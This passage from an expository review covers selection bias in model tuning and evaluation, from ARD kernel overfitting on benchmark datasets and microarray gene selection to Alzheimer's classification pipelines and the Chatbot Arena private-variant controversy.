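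In a further experiment, Vabalas and colleagues gave ten of the 50 features a real difference of half a standard deviation between the classes. The best possible error for such data is about 21.5%. With nested cross-validation, the error estimate fell as the sample grew and levelled off at about 23% from 700 cases. When the researchers chose features and settings on all the data, the error estimate was lower than the nested one at every sample size, and often zero below 60 cases.

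A researcher using the flawed method would therefore see the best results in the smallest studies, as in the review of autism research. Vabalas and colleagues conclude that such methods could explain the pattern, but the simulation does not show that they do. Small studies with poor results may be less likely to be published, and small samples may be more uniform than large ones, either of which could produce the same pattern.

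### From simulated to real data

These simulations can't tell us how large the effects are on real data, because their size depends most of all on the strength of the signal, which the researchers chose. Pure noise is useful because the true error is known to be 50%, but it is an extreme case. In Vabalas and colleagues' experiments, the gap between the flawed and nested error estimates was smaller at every sample size when the features carried a signal. A hospital's measurements probably have some relation to length of stay, but nobody knows how strong it is before the analysis.

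The generated features were also independent of one another, which gives a search more chances to find a spurious pattern than correlated features would. Hospital measurements such as pulse and temperature tend to be correlated, so the figures for 50 or 6,000 independent features may overstate the bias for the same number of real ones.

Simulating independent cases has the opposite effect, because it leaves out the repeated records from the same person that real datasets often contain. Baygin and colleagues give the example of 600 segments of brain recordings from 30 people, which is a sample of 30 for predictions about new people. Splitting such records at random puts the same person in both the training and test parts, which makes the error estimate too low even without any selection.

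Cawley and Talbot tested thirteen public benchmark datasets as well as their artificial problem. Schneider and colleagues judge Cawley and Talbot's evidence of tuning past the best point to be clearer on the artificial problem than in real-world settings. To see how common the problem is, they re-analysed seven public collections of tuning runs, counting only runs in which tuning had at some point improved on the first setting by more than a small margin. In about 60% of these, the search ended with the best of the models that had led at some point. In about 10%, it ended with a model worse than the first one tried.

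Some collections showed almost no overtuning, while two showed it in more than half the runs. In one collection that allowed a comparison by size, the odds of overtuning were about half as high with 5,000 cases as with 500, and 500 is still ten times as many cases as the ward has.

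## Cawley and Talbot's tests on thirteen public datasets

On the artificial problem with four clouds of cases, tuning past the best point raised the true error only slightly on average. Cawley and Talbot then used thirteen public datasets to test whether such tuning does enough harm to matter in ordinary work. Many researchers used this collection, published by Gunnar Rätsch and colleagues in 2001, to compare classifiers. Every dataset has two classes. Several are medical, such as heart and thyroid, while twonorm is computer-generated. The training sets have 140 to 1,300 cases and 2 to 60 features.

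Each dataset comes with 100 fixed random splits into training and test cases, or 20 for image and splice, which have the largest training sets. For each split, Cawley and Talbot tuned and fitted a classifier on the training cases, then measured the share of test cases it misclassified. The test error is the average of these shares over all the splits. It is a fair estimate of the true error for training sets of that size because the test cases are not used in tuning or fitting.

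On the banana dataset, one type of classifier beat another on 64 of the 100 splits and lost on the other 36, so a researcher with only one split could have picked either as the winner. Repeated splits don't add new cases, however. Every split of the heart dataset uses the same 270 cases, so the average is more precise for those cases than for the population they came from.

### One scale or one scale per feature

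The formula that kernel ridge regression uses to compare a new case with past cases is called the kernel. Cawley and Talbot compared a kernel that has one scale η for all features with a kernel that has a separate scale for each:

RBF: similarity(x, x′) = exp(−η Σ (xⱼ − xⱼ′)²)

ARD: similarity(x, x′) = exp(−Σ ηⱼ(xⱼ − xⱼ′)²)

RBF stands for radial basis function and ARD for automatic relevance determination. The RBF classifier has two hyper-parameters, including the penalty λ, however many features there are. The ARD classifier has one more hyper-parameter than there are features, so it has 14 on heart and 61 on splice. For every training set, Cawley and Talbot searched for the values that minimised PRESS, the sum of squared leave-one-out errors.

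ARD is attractive because it can use the data to reduce the influence of irrelevant features. Cai (2026), in *Sparsity by Default*, illustrates this with 120 simulated cases and two features, only one of which affects the outcome. After tuning, the useless feature's scale was nearly 7,000 times smaller than the useful one's, so the useless feature had almost no influence on the predictions. The physicist David MacKay, who introduced the method for neural networks, used it to win an energy-forecasting contest in 1993 against about 150 entrants.

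The ARD kernel becomes the RBF kernel when all its scales are equal, so the best possible ARD classifier is at least as good as the best possible RBF classifier on every dataset. If ARD does worse in practice, the search chose the scales poorly.

| Dataset | Training cases | Features | Test error, RBF | Test error, ARD | PRESS, ARD relative to RBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| banana | 400 | 2 | 10.6% | 10.6% | +0.2% |
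| breast cancer | 200 | 9 | 26.7% | 28.8% | −5.4% |
| diabetis | 468 | 8 | 23.3% | 24.5% | −3.2% |
| flare solar | 666 | 9 | 34.1% | 34.4% | −1.3% |
| german | 700 | 20 | 23.5% | 25.8% | −2.9% |
| heart | 170 | 13 | 16.7% | 22.8% | −13.0% |
| image | 1,300 | 18 | 3.0% | 2.2% | −39.9% |
| ringnorm | 400 | 20 | 1.6% | 2.8% | −2.3% |
| splice | 1,000 | 60 | 10.8% | 9.9% | −29.9% |
| thyroid | 140 | 5 | 4.7% | 4.7% | −25.1% |
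| titanic | 150 | 3 | 22.5% | 22.6% | −1.1% |
| twonorm | 400 | 20 | 2.8% | 4.3% | +9.5% |
| waveform | 400 | 21 | 9.8% | 11.8% | −8.5% |

ARD had a better (lower) PRESS, the selection criterion, than RBF on 11 of the 13 datasets, but a higher test error on 10, including banana, where the difference was 0.03 points. On heart, ARD's PRESS was 13% better than RBF's, but its test error was 22.8%, compared with 16.7% for RBF. Averaged over the thirteen datasets, ARD's test error was 1.15 points higher. By Cawley and Talbot's significance test, RBF was better on most of the datasets and ARD was better only on image.

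### Was the search to blame?

On banana and twonorm, ARD ended with a higher PRESS than RBF. This cannot happen if the search finds the lowest PRESS, because ARD can use the same settings as RBF. The optimiser must sometimes have stopped too early, so part of ARD's poor results could come from a bad search rather than overfitting.

In *Kernel Learning at the First Level of Inference*, Cawley and Talbot (2014) started every ARD search from the tuned RBF classifier. From there a search can only lower the criterion, so they attributed any rise in test error to overfitting the criterion. They used the same thirteen datasets and added a version of the four-cloud problem. ARD had a higher test error than the RBF classifier on ten of the fourteen, and on heart the error rose from 16.6% to 20.5%. On waveform, ARD's error was 12.7%, compared with 11.8% in the earlier experiment.

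The argument has a small gap because the criterion measures the squared difference between a classifier's score and the class, while the test error counts misclassified cases. A classifier can therefore improve on squared error without classifying more cases correctly. This might explain small differences, but it is unlikely to explain a rise of four points.

An ARD search that ends up worse than its starting point matches what Schneider and colleagues call severe overtuning, which they found in only about 10% of the tuning runs they counted. The two results are hard to compare because their runs started from a default or from the first setting tried, which tuning can often improve on, whereas the ARD searches started from a classifier that was already well tuned. Schneider and colleagues also describe a 2019 study by Fabris and Freitas, which examined automated tuning on 17 datasets and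 found that validation scores often overstated performance on datasets with 1,000 cases or fewer. Most of Cawley and Talbot's training sets are well below that size.

### Tuning by Bayesian evidence

Leave-one-out scores are known to be noisy, so ARD's trouble might be specific to PRESS. Cawley and Talbot therefore repeated the comparison with a Gaussian process classifier, which uses the same kernels but tunes them in a different way. It starts from a probability distribution over possible functions, and the kernel determines which functions are likely. The selection criterion is the evidence, which is the probability of the training outcomes averaged over all those functions. For a numerical outcome with normal noise, Cai gives its logarithm as

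log evidence = −½ yᵀK⁻¹y − ½ log|K| − (N/2) log 2π

Here y holds the N outcomes, and K is the table of similarities between all pairs of cases, scaled to the size of the signal, with the noise variance added on the diagonal. The first term measures how well the model fits the data, and the second penalizes flexibility. A kernel that allows many different patterns spreads its probability over all of them, leaving less for the one that occurred. Statisticians call this the Bayesian Occam's razor. There is no exact formula for yes-or-no outcomes, so Cawley and Talbot used a standard approximation.

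The criterion's penalty for complexity applies to a model whose scales are given. It doesn't account for a search through many combinations of scales to find the ones with the highest evidence, just as Cp doesn't account for a search through subsets. Choosing the scales this way can therefore still lead to overfitting, and Cai notes that other researchers had already observed this with ARD in 2004.

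The results were much like those with PRESS. ARD had higher evidence on all thirteen datasets but a higher test error on nine. On heart, the error rose from 16.7% to 19.8%. On ringnorm, it rose from 4.4% to 8.6%, even though the log evidence improved by 30, which means the training outcomes were about ten trillion times as probable under the ARD model.

The problem seems to be milder when the outcome is a number. Mohammed and Cawley, in *Over-Fitting in Model Selection with Gaussian Process Regression*, compared seven kernels on eleven datasets with 90 to 1,792 training cases and 4 to 99 features. ARD had the best evidence on most of the datasets, but its predictions were neither significantly better nor significantly worse than those of the matching kernel with one shared scale. They concluded that overfitting in model selection is still a problem in regression, but a smaller one than in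 classification. The comparison could easily have missed a modest difference, because it covered only eleven datasets and some of the test sets were very small (one had only ten cases).

### Where separate scales helped

ARD was clearly better than RBF on image, where it reduced the test error from 3.0% to 2.2% with kernel ridge regression and from 2.8% to 2.2% with the Gaussian process. On splice, the error fell from 10.8% to 9.9% with kernel ridge regression and from 11.6% to 8.6% with the Gaussian process. In the 2014 experiment, where the searches started from the RBF solution, ARD's error on splice was 4.9%, less than half that of RBF. The first experiment had therefore underestimated the benefit of separate scales on this dataset, probably because many searches through 61 hyper-parameters got stuck.

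The 2014 paper connects these differences to the kind of features in each dataset. Some of the 60 features in splice appear to be uninformative, so shrinking their scales removes noise from the comparison between cases. In twonorm, all 20 features are equally important, so a single shared scale is exactly right and separate scales can only introduce errors. The tuned scales were similar across features on the whole but varied greatly between training sets, and the test error rose from 2.8% to 4.5%. Thyroid lies in between, since all five features are useful but some may be more useful than others. Separate scales could have helped there, but ARD did no better than RBF because 140 cases were too few to tune the scales reliably.

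Image and splice also have the two largest training sets, so these results don't separate the effect of more data from the effect of features that need unequal scales. The number of cases per feature does not explain the pattern by itself, since ARD won on splice with 17 and lost on twonorm with 20.

### From tuned scales to chosen features

Cawley and Talbot's comparison is often relevant to arguments for using fewer features, but it did not test them directly. The experiment varied the number of hyper-parameters, and both classifiers received every feature in the dataset. The result can be read as evidence against using fewer features, because ARD, which can shrink some features almost out of the model, usually did worse than RBF, which gives them all the same scale.

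Setting a feature's scale to zero removes it from the model, so choosing a subset of features for an RBF classifier is the same as tuning an ARD classifier whose scales can each be only zero or a common value η. The heart dataset has 13 features, which gives 2¹³, or 8,192, subsets. The ARD search covers all of these and every combination of scales in between. If noise in the criterion can lead that search to a bad combination of scales, it can also lead feature selection to a bad subset.

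The size of the effect does not carry over to subset search. Choosing whether to keep each feature offers fewer ways to fit noise than tuning a scale that can take any value, so subset search might overfit less. But it reacts more abruptly to small changes in the data. Cai also stresses that ARD's scales approach zero without reaching it, so researchers who want to discard features must choose a cut-off, which is one more choice that can be fitted to the sample.

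A method that Cawley and Talbot proposed in 2014 gives more direct evidence that the tuning did the harm. It keeps a separate scale for every feature but fits the scales together with the coefficients, under a penalty on large scales, so cross-validation chooses only two numbers. On the heart dataset, its test error was 17.7%, against 20.2% for an ARD classifier that had tuned all its scales by five-fold cross-validation. On waveform, it was 10.5% against 12.6%. Over the fourteen datasets, the new method was no longer significantly worse than RBF, though it was not better either. Both ARD classifiers used the same features and kernel, and they differed mainly in how many settings cross-validation had to choose.

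For the ward, these experiments are a warning against using 50 records to decide how much weight each of 20 measurements deserves. They don't show that a classifier using three measurements, chosen from earlier medical knowledge, would beat one using all 20. Cawley and Talbot made a related general claim in 2014, that a simple but incorrect model will often beat a more correct, complex one when data are scarce, because the simple model's parameters can be estimated more reliably. Their example is a text classifier that treats every word as independent of the others, which is false but leaves far fewer parameters to estimate.

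### Tuning once on all the data

The ARD comparison concerns the prediction claim because it measures how well the selected classifiers perform on new cases. For the reporting claim, Cawley and Talbot kept the classifier fixed and changed how they estimated its error. They used ten-fold cross-validation and a kernel ridge regression classifier with a single shared scale and only two hyper-parameters.

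In external selection, a researcher chooses λ and η once on all the cases, often in a preliminary study, and then runs ten-fold cross-validation with those values fixed. The coefficients tested on each fold are fitted only to the other nine, but λ and η have already been adjusted to all ten, including the test fold. Internal selection avoids this by choosing λ and η again within each training set, which makes it a form of nested cross-validation.

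External selection gave the lower error estimate on all thirteen datasets. The gap ranged from 0.02 percentage points on twonorm to 1.19 on breast cancer, where the estimates were 26.3% and 27.5%. The median gap was 0.20 points, and the gap was more than twice its standard error on every dataset except splice and twonorm. On thyroid, the estimates were 3.7% and 4.3%, so the one from external selection left out about one error in eight.

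Part of the gap may arise because internal selection slightly overestimates the error of the classifier the researcher will actually use, rather than from optimism in the other estimate. Internal selection tunes the settings on 90% of the cases, and these settings are probably a little worse than those tuned on the full set. This effect should be small with ten folds, but the true error on these datasets is unknown, and the experiment measures only the difference between two estimates.

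These gaps are far smaller than the 8 to 12 points that Varma and Simon found in their simulations of useless features. The public datasets have a real signal and several times as many cases as the 40 in the simulations. Training set size also seems to matter within the collection, since the three largest gaps, on breast cancer, thyroid and titanic, come from three of the four smallest training sets. With 50 cases, the ward should expect a larger gap than most of these datasets had.

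A patient or doctor would hardly notice a gap of 0.2 points, but researchers who compare algorithms often look for differences of this size. Cawley and Talbot tested three algorithms with internal selection: kernel ridge regression, the Gaussian process classifier, and kernel logistic regression, which predicts probabilities. The algorithms' average ranks were 1.92, 2.00 and 2.08, where 1 is best, and the differences were not significant. The test errors of the best and worst of the three differed by a median of 0.21 points, almost the same as the median gap between external and internal selection. On seven of the thirteen datasets, the choice of protocol made more difference than the choice of algorithm.

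Cawley and Talbot did not try external selection with the ARD kernel. The bias would probably be larger, since ARD has many more settings to adjust to the test cases. If so, comparing a simple classifier with a complex one in this way would unfairly favour the complex one. On the heart dataset, ARD scored 13% better than the simpler kernel on PRESS, which is computed from the tuning data, but its test error was six points worse.

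### The median protocol

Most researchers who used these thirteen datasets followed a procedure from the 2001 paper that introduced them. They tuned the hyper-parameters on the training sets of only the first five splits, took the median of the five values for each hyper-parameter, and used those medians for all 100 splits. This saved time in 2001, when workstations were too slow to tune separately on every split. Cawley and Talbot cite ten papers from 2002 to 2009 that adopted the procedure.

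One problem is that cases from the first five training sets reappear in the test sets of other splits. The overlap is nearly complete on a small dataset such as Heart, where each split puts 170 of the 270 cases in the training set. The chance that a given case misses all five training sets is (100/270)⁵, or about 0.7%, so about two cases played no part in tuning.

With kernel ridge regression, the median protocol gave a lower test error than internal selection on 11 of the 13 datasets. The largest difference was on the heart dataset, where the error was 15.7% instead of 16.7%. Cawley and Talbot then compared kernel ridge regression under the median protocol with the other two algorithms under internal selection, as a reader might do with figures from different papers. Kernel ridge regression was significantly better, with an average rank of 1.23 against 2.38 for each of the others, but the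 three algorithms had been practically tied when they all used internal selection.

### A bias without reused test cases

Cawley and Talbot returned to the four-cloud problem to check whether reused test cases fully explained the lower error. In each of 100 replications, they drew 100 training sets of 64 cases and a test set of 4,096 cases, with no case in common. The median protocol still gave a clearly lower test error than tuning each training set separately (p < 0.001), so reuse was not the only reason.

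The remaining cause is that a median of five tuned values is more stable than a single one. Suppose the tuned values of a hyper-parameter are normally distributed around the best value on a logarithmic scale. The median of five independent values then has about 29% of the variance of one value. If the true error rises with the square of the distance from the best value, using the median removes about 71% of the average loss caused by poor tuning.

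The resulting classifiers do predict better, so their test error is correct for those settings. It is too low as an estimate of what a researcher with 64 cases can achieve, because the settings come from five training sets, or 320 cases. A ward with 50 records doesn't have another 200 for tuning, and if it did, the staff would do better to fit the classifier to all 250 as well.

### Which methods the protocol favours

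A biased protocol could still be useful for ranking algorithms if it lowered every algorithm's estimated error by the same amount. Cawley and Talbot tested this by comparing the bias for kernel ridge regression, tuned by leave-one-out scores, with the bias for the Gaussian process classifier, tuned by evidence. The biases differed significantly on five of the thirteen datasets, each time in favour of kernel ridge regression. On the heart dataset, the median protocol lowered the estimated error by 1.01 points for kernel ridge regression and 0.27 for the Gaussian process. When all three algorithms used the median protocol, kernel ridge regression had the best average rank, 1.54 against 2.23 for each of the others, but the difference was not significant.

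In their last experiment with the protocol, Cawley and Talbot made the selection criterion noisier on purpose. They tuned kernel ridge regression on random splits of each training set, with 90% of the cases for fitting and 10% for scoring, and averaged the scores over a number of splits. With few splits the average is very noisy, since each split of the heart dataset, for instance, scores a setting on only 17 cases. They varied the number of splits and compared the results with those of the other two algorithms, tuned as before.

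With internal selection and five splits or fewer, kernel ridge regression did clearly worse than the other two algorithms because its settings had overfitted the noisy scores. The three algorithms became nearly equal as the number of splits grew. The median protocol hid the weakness of kernel ridge regression with few splits, because taking medians smoothed out the badly chosen settings. The protocol helped the least reliable tuning method most, and a researcher who relied on it could have recommended that method to someone with a single small dataset, who has no other splits to take a median over.

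## Published results that shrank when re-examined

On the thirteen public datasets, which had at least 140 training cases and at most 60 features, choosing the settings on all the cases usually lowered the error estimate only slightly. Cancer researchers who began using microarrays around 2000 typically measured thousands of genes in only 10 to 100 tissue samples. Some reported classifiers that used only two or three genes and made almost no mistakes, which would be strong evidence for parsimony if the error estimates were right.

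### Genes chosen on all the samples

In *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, Ambroise and McLachlan (2002) re-examined two widely used datasets. One covers 2,000 genes in 62 samples of colon tissue, 40 from tumours and 22 normal. The other covers 7,129 genes in 72 samples from two types of leukaemia.

An earlier team had reported at least 90% accuracy on both datasets with two or three genes. It chose the genes using every sample, then split the samples at random 200 times, each time fitting the classifier to one part and testing it on the rest.

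Ambroise and McLachlan first reproduced this kind of result. They used Fisher's linear discriminant, which weights the features to separate the two classes as much as possible relative to the spread within each class. They added genes one at a time from a shortlist of 400, according to the leave-one-out error. They then repeated the search inside ten-fold cross-validation. The shortlist still came from all the samples, which leaves a small bias that they ignored.

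| Data and classifier | Error estimate, genes chosen on all samples | Error estimate, genes chosen again for each fold |
|---|---|---|
| Colon, Fisher's discriminant | 6.5% (three genes) | about 15% (more than seven genes) |
| Leukaemia, Fisher's discriminant | 0% (three genes) | about 5% |
| Colon with shuffled labels, SVM | about 10% (eight genes) | 40–45% |

(They call the first kind of cross-validation internal and the second external, the reverse of Cawley and Talbot's usage.)

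For the last row, Ambroise and McLachlan shuffled the tumour and normal labels among the colon samples 20 times, which destroys any link between genes and diagnosis. An SVM that discarded genes step by step still had a leave-one-out error close to zero with 128 genes, because those genes had been chosen using all 62 samples. Guessing "tumour" at random, as often as tumours occur in the data, would be wrong about 46% of the time, so the corrected estimate of 40 to 45% is close to what data with no such link should give.

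The gap also depends on how hard the cases are to classify. With the true labels and all the samples, the SVM's gap was 10 to 15 percentage points on the colon data but only 2 to 3 on the leukaemia data, where the classes are easier to separate. Six colon samples have doubtful labels, and removing them nearly eliminated the gap on the colon data. Ambroise and McLachlan note that this is expected, since any classifier does well once the difficult samples are removed.

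Their results also show that discarding genes did not improve the SVM's predictions. The corrected error estimate stayed nearly constant until about 64 genes remained, with more than 95% discarded, and then rose sharply. An SVM limits the size of its coefficients, which probably reduces overfitting even when it uses every gene. An SVM with two or three genes would be well inside the range where the error was rising.

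The corrected figures estimate the error of the search procedure, not of the particular classifier that was published. When the search is repeated without some of the samples, it usually finds a set that shares only a few genes with the original. The three genes in a particular paper might do better or worse on new patients than the corrected figure, and re-analysing the old samples cannot show which.

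### A harder search hides more of the bias

Testing genes one at a time can miss genes that are informative only in combination. Lecocke and Hess (2007), in *An Empirical Study of Univariate and Genetic Algorithm-Based Feature Selection*, tested whether searching for sets of genes would give better classifiers. They used three types of classifier on six published cancer datasets with 50 to 102 samples and 2,000 to 12,625 genes.

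The simple method ranked the genes by a t-test and kept the top few. The other method, a genetic algorithm, started with random sets of genes and kept those that best separated the two classes. It then combined parts of the surviving sets, occasionally swapped in a new gene, and repeated the process for many generations.

Lecocke and Hess compared three errors for each method: the apparent error, the cross-validation error with genes chosen on all the samples, and the cross-validation error with genes chosen again for each fold. They call the gap between the first two "optimism bias" and the gap between the last two "selection bias". Their sum is the total optimism, as far as cross-validation can measure it. The first two rows below come from subtracting the paper's rounded gaps from the errors in the third row.

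| | t-test, one gene at a time | Genetic algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent error | about 7% | about 5% |
| Cross-validation, genes chosen on all samples | about 11% | about 7% |
| Cross-validation, genes chosen again for each fold | 14.2% | 14.6% |
| Optimism bias (first gap) | 4 points | 2 points |
| Selection bias (second gap) | 3 points | 8 points |

The genetic algorithm and the t-test predict about equally well, but the total optimism is 10 points for the genetic algorithm and 7 for the t-test. A researcher who chooses the genes on all the samples, then checks for overfitting by comparing the apparent error with ordinary cross-validation, would see the opposite pattern. The gap is 2 points for the genetic algorithm and 4 for the t-test, so the genetic algorithm seems to overfit less. Its error estimate also looks much better, at 7% against 11%.

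The difference arises because the fitting to noise happens at different stages. A t-test scores each gene separately, so much of the fitting to noise happens later, when the classifier sets the coefficients that combine the chosen genes. Ordinary cross-validation detects this because it refits the coefficients without the held-out samples. The genetic algorithm scores whole sets of genes by how well they separate all the samples, including those that cross-validation will later hold out. The noise then affects the choice of genes, which ordinary cross-validation does not repeat. The search is also much larger, since 2,000 genes give 2,000 t-test scores but about 265 trillion possible sets of five.

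For sets of four or more, most of the genes chosen by the genetic algorithm ranked outside the t-test's top 100 on nearly every dataset. Lecocke and Hess also tried a two-stage version of the algorithm, which had a selection bias of 7.5 points and an error of 14.2%. These results favour a simpler search, but they don't show that fewer genes predict better, because the study compared ways of choosing genes.

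### Hundreds of pipelines, one collection of brain scans

A whole research field can also search through many models, even if each team validates its own classifier correctly. By 2016, teams had published hundreds of pipelines for diagnosing Alzheimer's disease from brain scans, each combining image processing, features and a classifier. Most of the recent studies had drawn overlapping groups of patients from one public collection, the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative. If teams publish only their impressive results, the field is in effect reporting the best of many scores on much the same patients. Other teams may even reproduce a result that was high by chance, because they use many of the same patients.

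Mendelson, Zuluaga and colleagues (2016), in *Selection bias in the reported performances of AD classification pipelines*, simulated this process with 264 pipelines, each combining one of 48 feature sets with one of six classifiers (some combinations were impossible). The detection task was to distinguish 252 Alzheimer's patients from 372 healthy people. The prognosis task was to predict which of 365 people with mild cognitive impairment would develop Alzheimer's within two years, and 135 did.

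For each sample size, the researchers drew two non-overlapping groups of people and cross-validated all the pipelines in each group. They picked the best pipeline in the first group and looked up its accuracy in the second. They then swapped the groups and repeated the procedure 2,000 times. The average drop in accuracy from the group used for selection to the other group measures the selection bias.

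For prognosis with 160 people, the accuracy of the best and worst pipelines differed by about 16 percentage points in the group used to rank them, but by only about 6 points in the other group. The bias was roughly proportional to one over the square root of the sample size. For prognosis, it was large enough that the winning pipeline appeared more accurate with 50 people than with 160, although it was actually less accurate.

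Mendelson and colleagues also measured how much of the field's apparent progress would be real. They compared the accuracy of a single random pipeline with that of the best of a larger pool, counting the gain in the first group as apparent progress and the gain in the second as real progress. In detection, most of the apparent progress was real with more than 150 people. In prognosis, the real share did not exceed half at any sample size, and it fell as the pool grew because each added pipeline raised the apparent accuracy more than the real accuracy.

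In Mendelson and colleagues' experiment, choosing from more pipelines still raised the real accuracy. The claim that searching makes error estimates too low held strongly there, even though searching improved predictions. By contrast, Cawley and Talbot's classifiers with a separate scale for each feature often did worse than simpler ones. The results may differ because the 264 pipelines were a fixed list of plausible recipes, some much better than others, whereas a search over continuous scales can reach many poor settings that happen to score well.

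Mendelson and colleagues suggest that practitioners may prefer simpler pipelines with fewer adjustable parameters, even when more complex ones report higher accuracy. Their experiment found no evidence that the complex pipelines predict worse, so the reason for this preference would be distrust of the reported accuracy. They call their results indicative because they could not reproduce the published pipelines exactly and used simpler ones.

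### Small studies with high accuracy

Smaller studies report higher accuracy in Alzheimer's research, as Vabalas and colleagues also found in autism research. *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science* (Saidi, Dasarathy and Berisha, 2024) lists 31 studies that used brain scans to distinguish Alzheimer's patients from healthy people. The 13 studies with 60 participants or fewer report an average accuracy of 94%, and the eight with more than 200 report 84%. All four studies that claim perfect accuracy are among the 13 smallest.

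Saidi and colleagues tried to separate the effect of flawed validation from that of selective publication by modelling the accuracy that a team measures on n cases:

measured accuracy = A + αnᵝ + ζ/√n + random error

The first two terms are the true learning curve, the average accuracy that models in the field reach with n cases. Both α and β are negative, so the curve rises towards the limit A as n grows. The term ζ/√n is the extra accuracy that teams appear to gain by reusing test cases or choosing features on all the data. Saidi and colleagues call it overfitting, although it measures how much the score is inflated, not a loss of true accuracy. The random error has a standard deviation of c/√n. The model assumes that a team publishes its result only if the measured accuracy is above a threshold, and that this threshold is lower for larger samples.

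One simulated field has A = 0.75, α = −0.75, β = −0.57, ζ = 0.85 and c = 0.4. Its true accuracy rises from 67% with 50 cases to 74% with 1,000. Reusing the data adds 12 points to the measured accuracy at 50 cases but only 3 at 1,000. If teams with 50 cases publish only results above 80%, their published accuracies average 84%. With 1,000 cases, the average is 76% even if every team publishes. Published accuracy therefore falls by 8 points between 50 and 1,000 cases, even though true accuracy rises by 7.

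The model can separate data reuse from a publication threshold because they affect the spread of results differently. Reusing data raises all the results at a given sample size by the same amount, which leaves their spread unchanged. A publication threshold removes the low results, which raises the average and narrows the spread. Saidi and colleagues fit the model's constants to both the average and the spread of the published accuracies. In one test, where 20 simulated teams chose features on all their data and published only results above a threshold, the method recovered a learning curve close to the true one.

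Real literatures provide less information. Only five sample sizes occur more than once among the 31 Alzheimer's studies, so there is little direct evidence of the spread at any given size. The effect of reusing data is also hard to separate from the learning curve. If β is −0.5, both are proportional to one over the square root of n and can't be separated, however many results are published. The limit A depends less on this separation, since both effects vanish in large samples. The table compares the estimated limits with results from later, larger studies where Saidi and colleagues found such a study.

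| Task (patients against healthy people) | Estimated limit (95% interval) | Accuracy in a later large study |
|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's, brain scans | 88% (84–96%) | 91%, 85,721 cases |
| Schizophrenia, brain scans | 73% (70–81%) | 80%, 1,100 cases |
| Autism, brain scans | 87% (80–93%) | 75%, 1,026 cases |
| Attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, brain scans | 59% (50–68%) | |
| Alzheimer's, speech | 79% (75–83%) | |
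| Other cognitive impairment, speech | 76% (71–86%) | |
| Autism, several kinds of data | 72% (65–77%) | |

The estimates for Alzheimer's and schizophrenia agree with the larger studies, within wide intervals. For autism, the whole interval is above the large study's accuracy of 75%. Saidi and colleagues take this as a sign that the large study's model could be improved. It is at least as likely that their correction was too weak, since their estimate from the other set of autism studies, which used several kinds of data, is only 72%. They also discarded the lowest reported accuracies as outliers before fitting the model, so the corrected limits depend partly on the cutoff they chose.

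Nobody knows the true limits, so the corrected figures can't be checked against them. The figures also describe the average model in a field, so they don't give the true error of any one published classifier.

### Testing the submitted model itself

Competition organisers can measure each classifier's error directly, because they test every entry on cases the entrants have never seen. Mendelson and colleagues cite a dementia competition in which all 29 contestants overestimated the accuracy of their classifiers, by almost 20 points on average. In a 2014 competition on another medical imaging task, 46 of the 48 entries performed worse than their entrants had estimated. These gaps may be larger than those in ordinary papers, since contestants who expect an independent test may take less care with their own estimates. Some of the gap could also arise because the test patients differed from the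 ones the entrants trained on.

Public leaderboards for AI models also test the submitted model, but the selection bias can return if developers see scores before deciding what to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a website where users type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous language models and vote for the better one. A statistical method converts the votes into a score for each model, adjusted for the strength of its opponents.

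Singh and colleagues found that some companies had tested many private variants of a model and then published the score of only one. They counted 27 private variants from Meta shortly before it released its Llama 4 models. In a simulation where the variants had an average score of 1,200, the best of 20 scored about 50 points above that average. (A summary in the same paper gives a gain of about 100 points for only ten variants, which does not fit with this figure.)

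They also submitted two identical copies of one of their own models to the real leaderboard. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, objecting that the simulated gain depends on a variance that Singh and colleagues had chosen arbitrarily. By LMArena's own analysis, testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes raises the score by about 11 points, and the gain fades as new users vote. LMArena also noted that the confidence intervals of the two identical copies overlap, and that any company may test private variants. It argued that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model.

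Much of the disagreement concerns how widely the scores vary. By the best-of-K calculation, a 50-point gain from 20 variants requires a standard deviation of about 27 points, while an 11-point gain from 50 variants requires only about 5. In the setup that Singh and colleagues describe, the variants also differ in true ability, so some of the 50 points would be real improvement. The identical copies give a more direct measure of chance. Their intervals were about ±21 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 11 if they are 95% intervals. The best of 27 identical models, each with as few votes as these copies, would then score about 20 points too high. LMArena is right that a 17-point difference between the copies is ordinary noise, but a company that publishes only its best score benefits from that noise.

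New votes reduce the bias gradually. LMArena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes after its release. If the model already had 2,000 votes and the score weights all votes about equally, the new votes would only halve the bias.

The blogger Simon Willison criticised the operators' first public reply for ignoring the hidden scores. Publishing those scores would help the community judge how well each company builds models. Both sides have commercial interests. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which submits models to the leaderboard. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the leaderboard, now called Arena, had reached $100 million in annualised revenue from paid evaluations by June 2026.

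Banning private variants would not remove the bias entirely. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) explains that ranking favours lucky scores even when the list of models is fixed and each model is tested only once, on unseen tasks. It proposes estimating the bias at each position by repeatedly ranking the models on random samples of the results. In the Alzheimer's experiment, the pipelines' scores were on average too good near the top of the ranking and too bad near the bottom.

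## Simple and complex predictors compared on small datasets

Re-examinations of published work mostly provide evidence on the reporting claim. The closest evidence on the prediction claim comes from fitting simple and complex predictors to the same cases.

### A childhood survey and 484 outcomes

Researchers have twice compared simple and complex predictors on data from the Future of Families and Child Wellbeing Study, which follows children born in large US cities between 1998 and 2000. In the Fragile Families Challenge, which reported its results in 2020, hundreds of researchers competed to predict six outcomes at age 15 from data collected at birth and at ages 1, 3, 5 and 9. The best entries did only modestly better than a linear regression on four variables chosen by an expert in the field.

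In October 2026, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, extended the exercise to 484 outcomes, from school suspensions to household income. They used 2,121 families and more than 15,000 features, or about seven features per family. (They kept a second half of the sample untouched, to run the finished procedure on it once after peer review.)

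For each outcome, the study tried up to 340 pipelines. Each combined one of two ways of scaling the features, one of ten ways of selecting them and one of 17 types of model, from linear regression to neural networks. The selection step ranked the features by how strongly each was individually associated with the outcome and kept the top 1, 5, 10, 25 or 50. Counting different hyper-parameter settings, there were up to 15,160 models per outcome.

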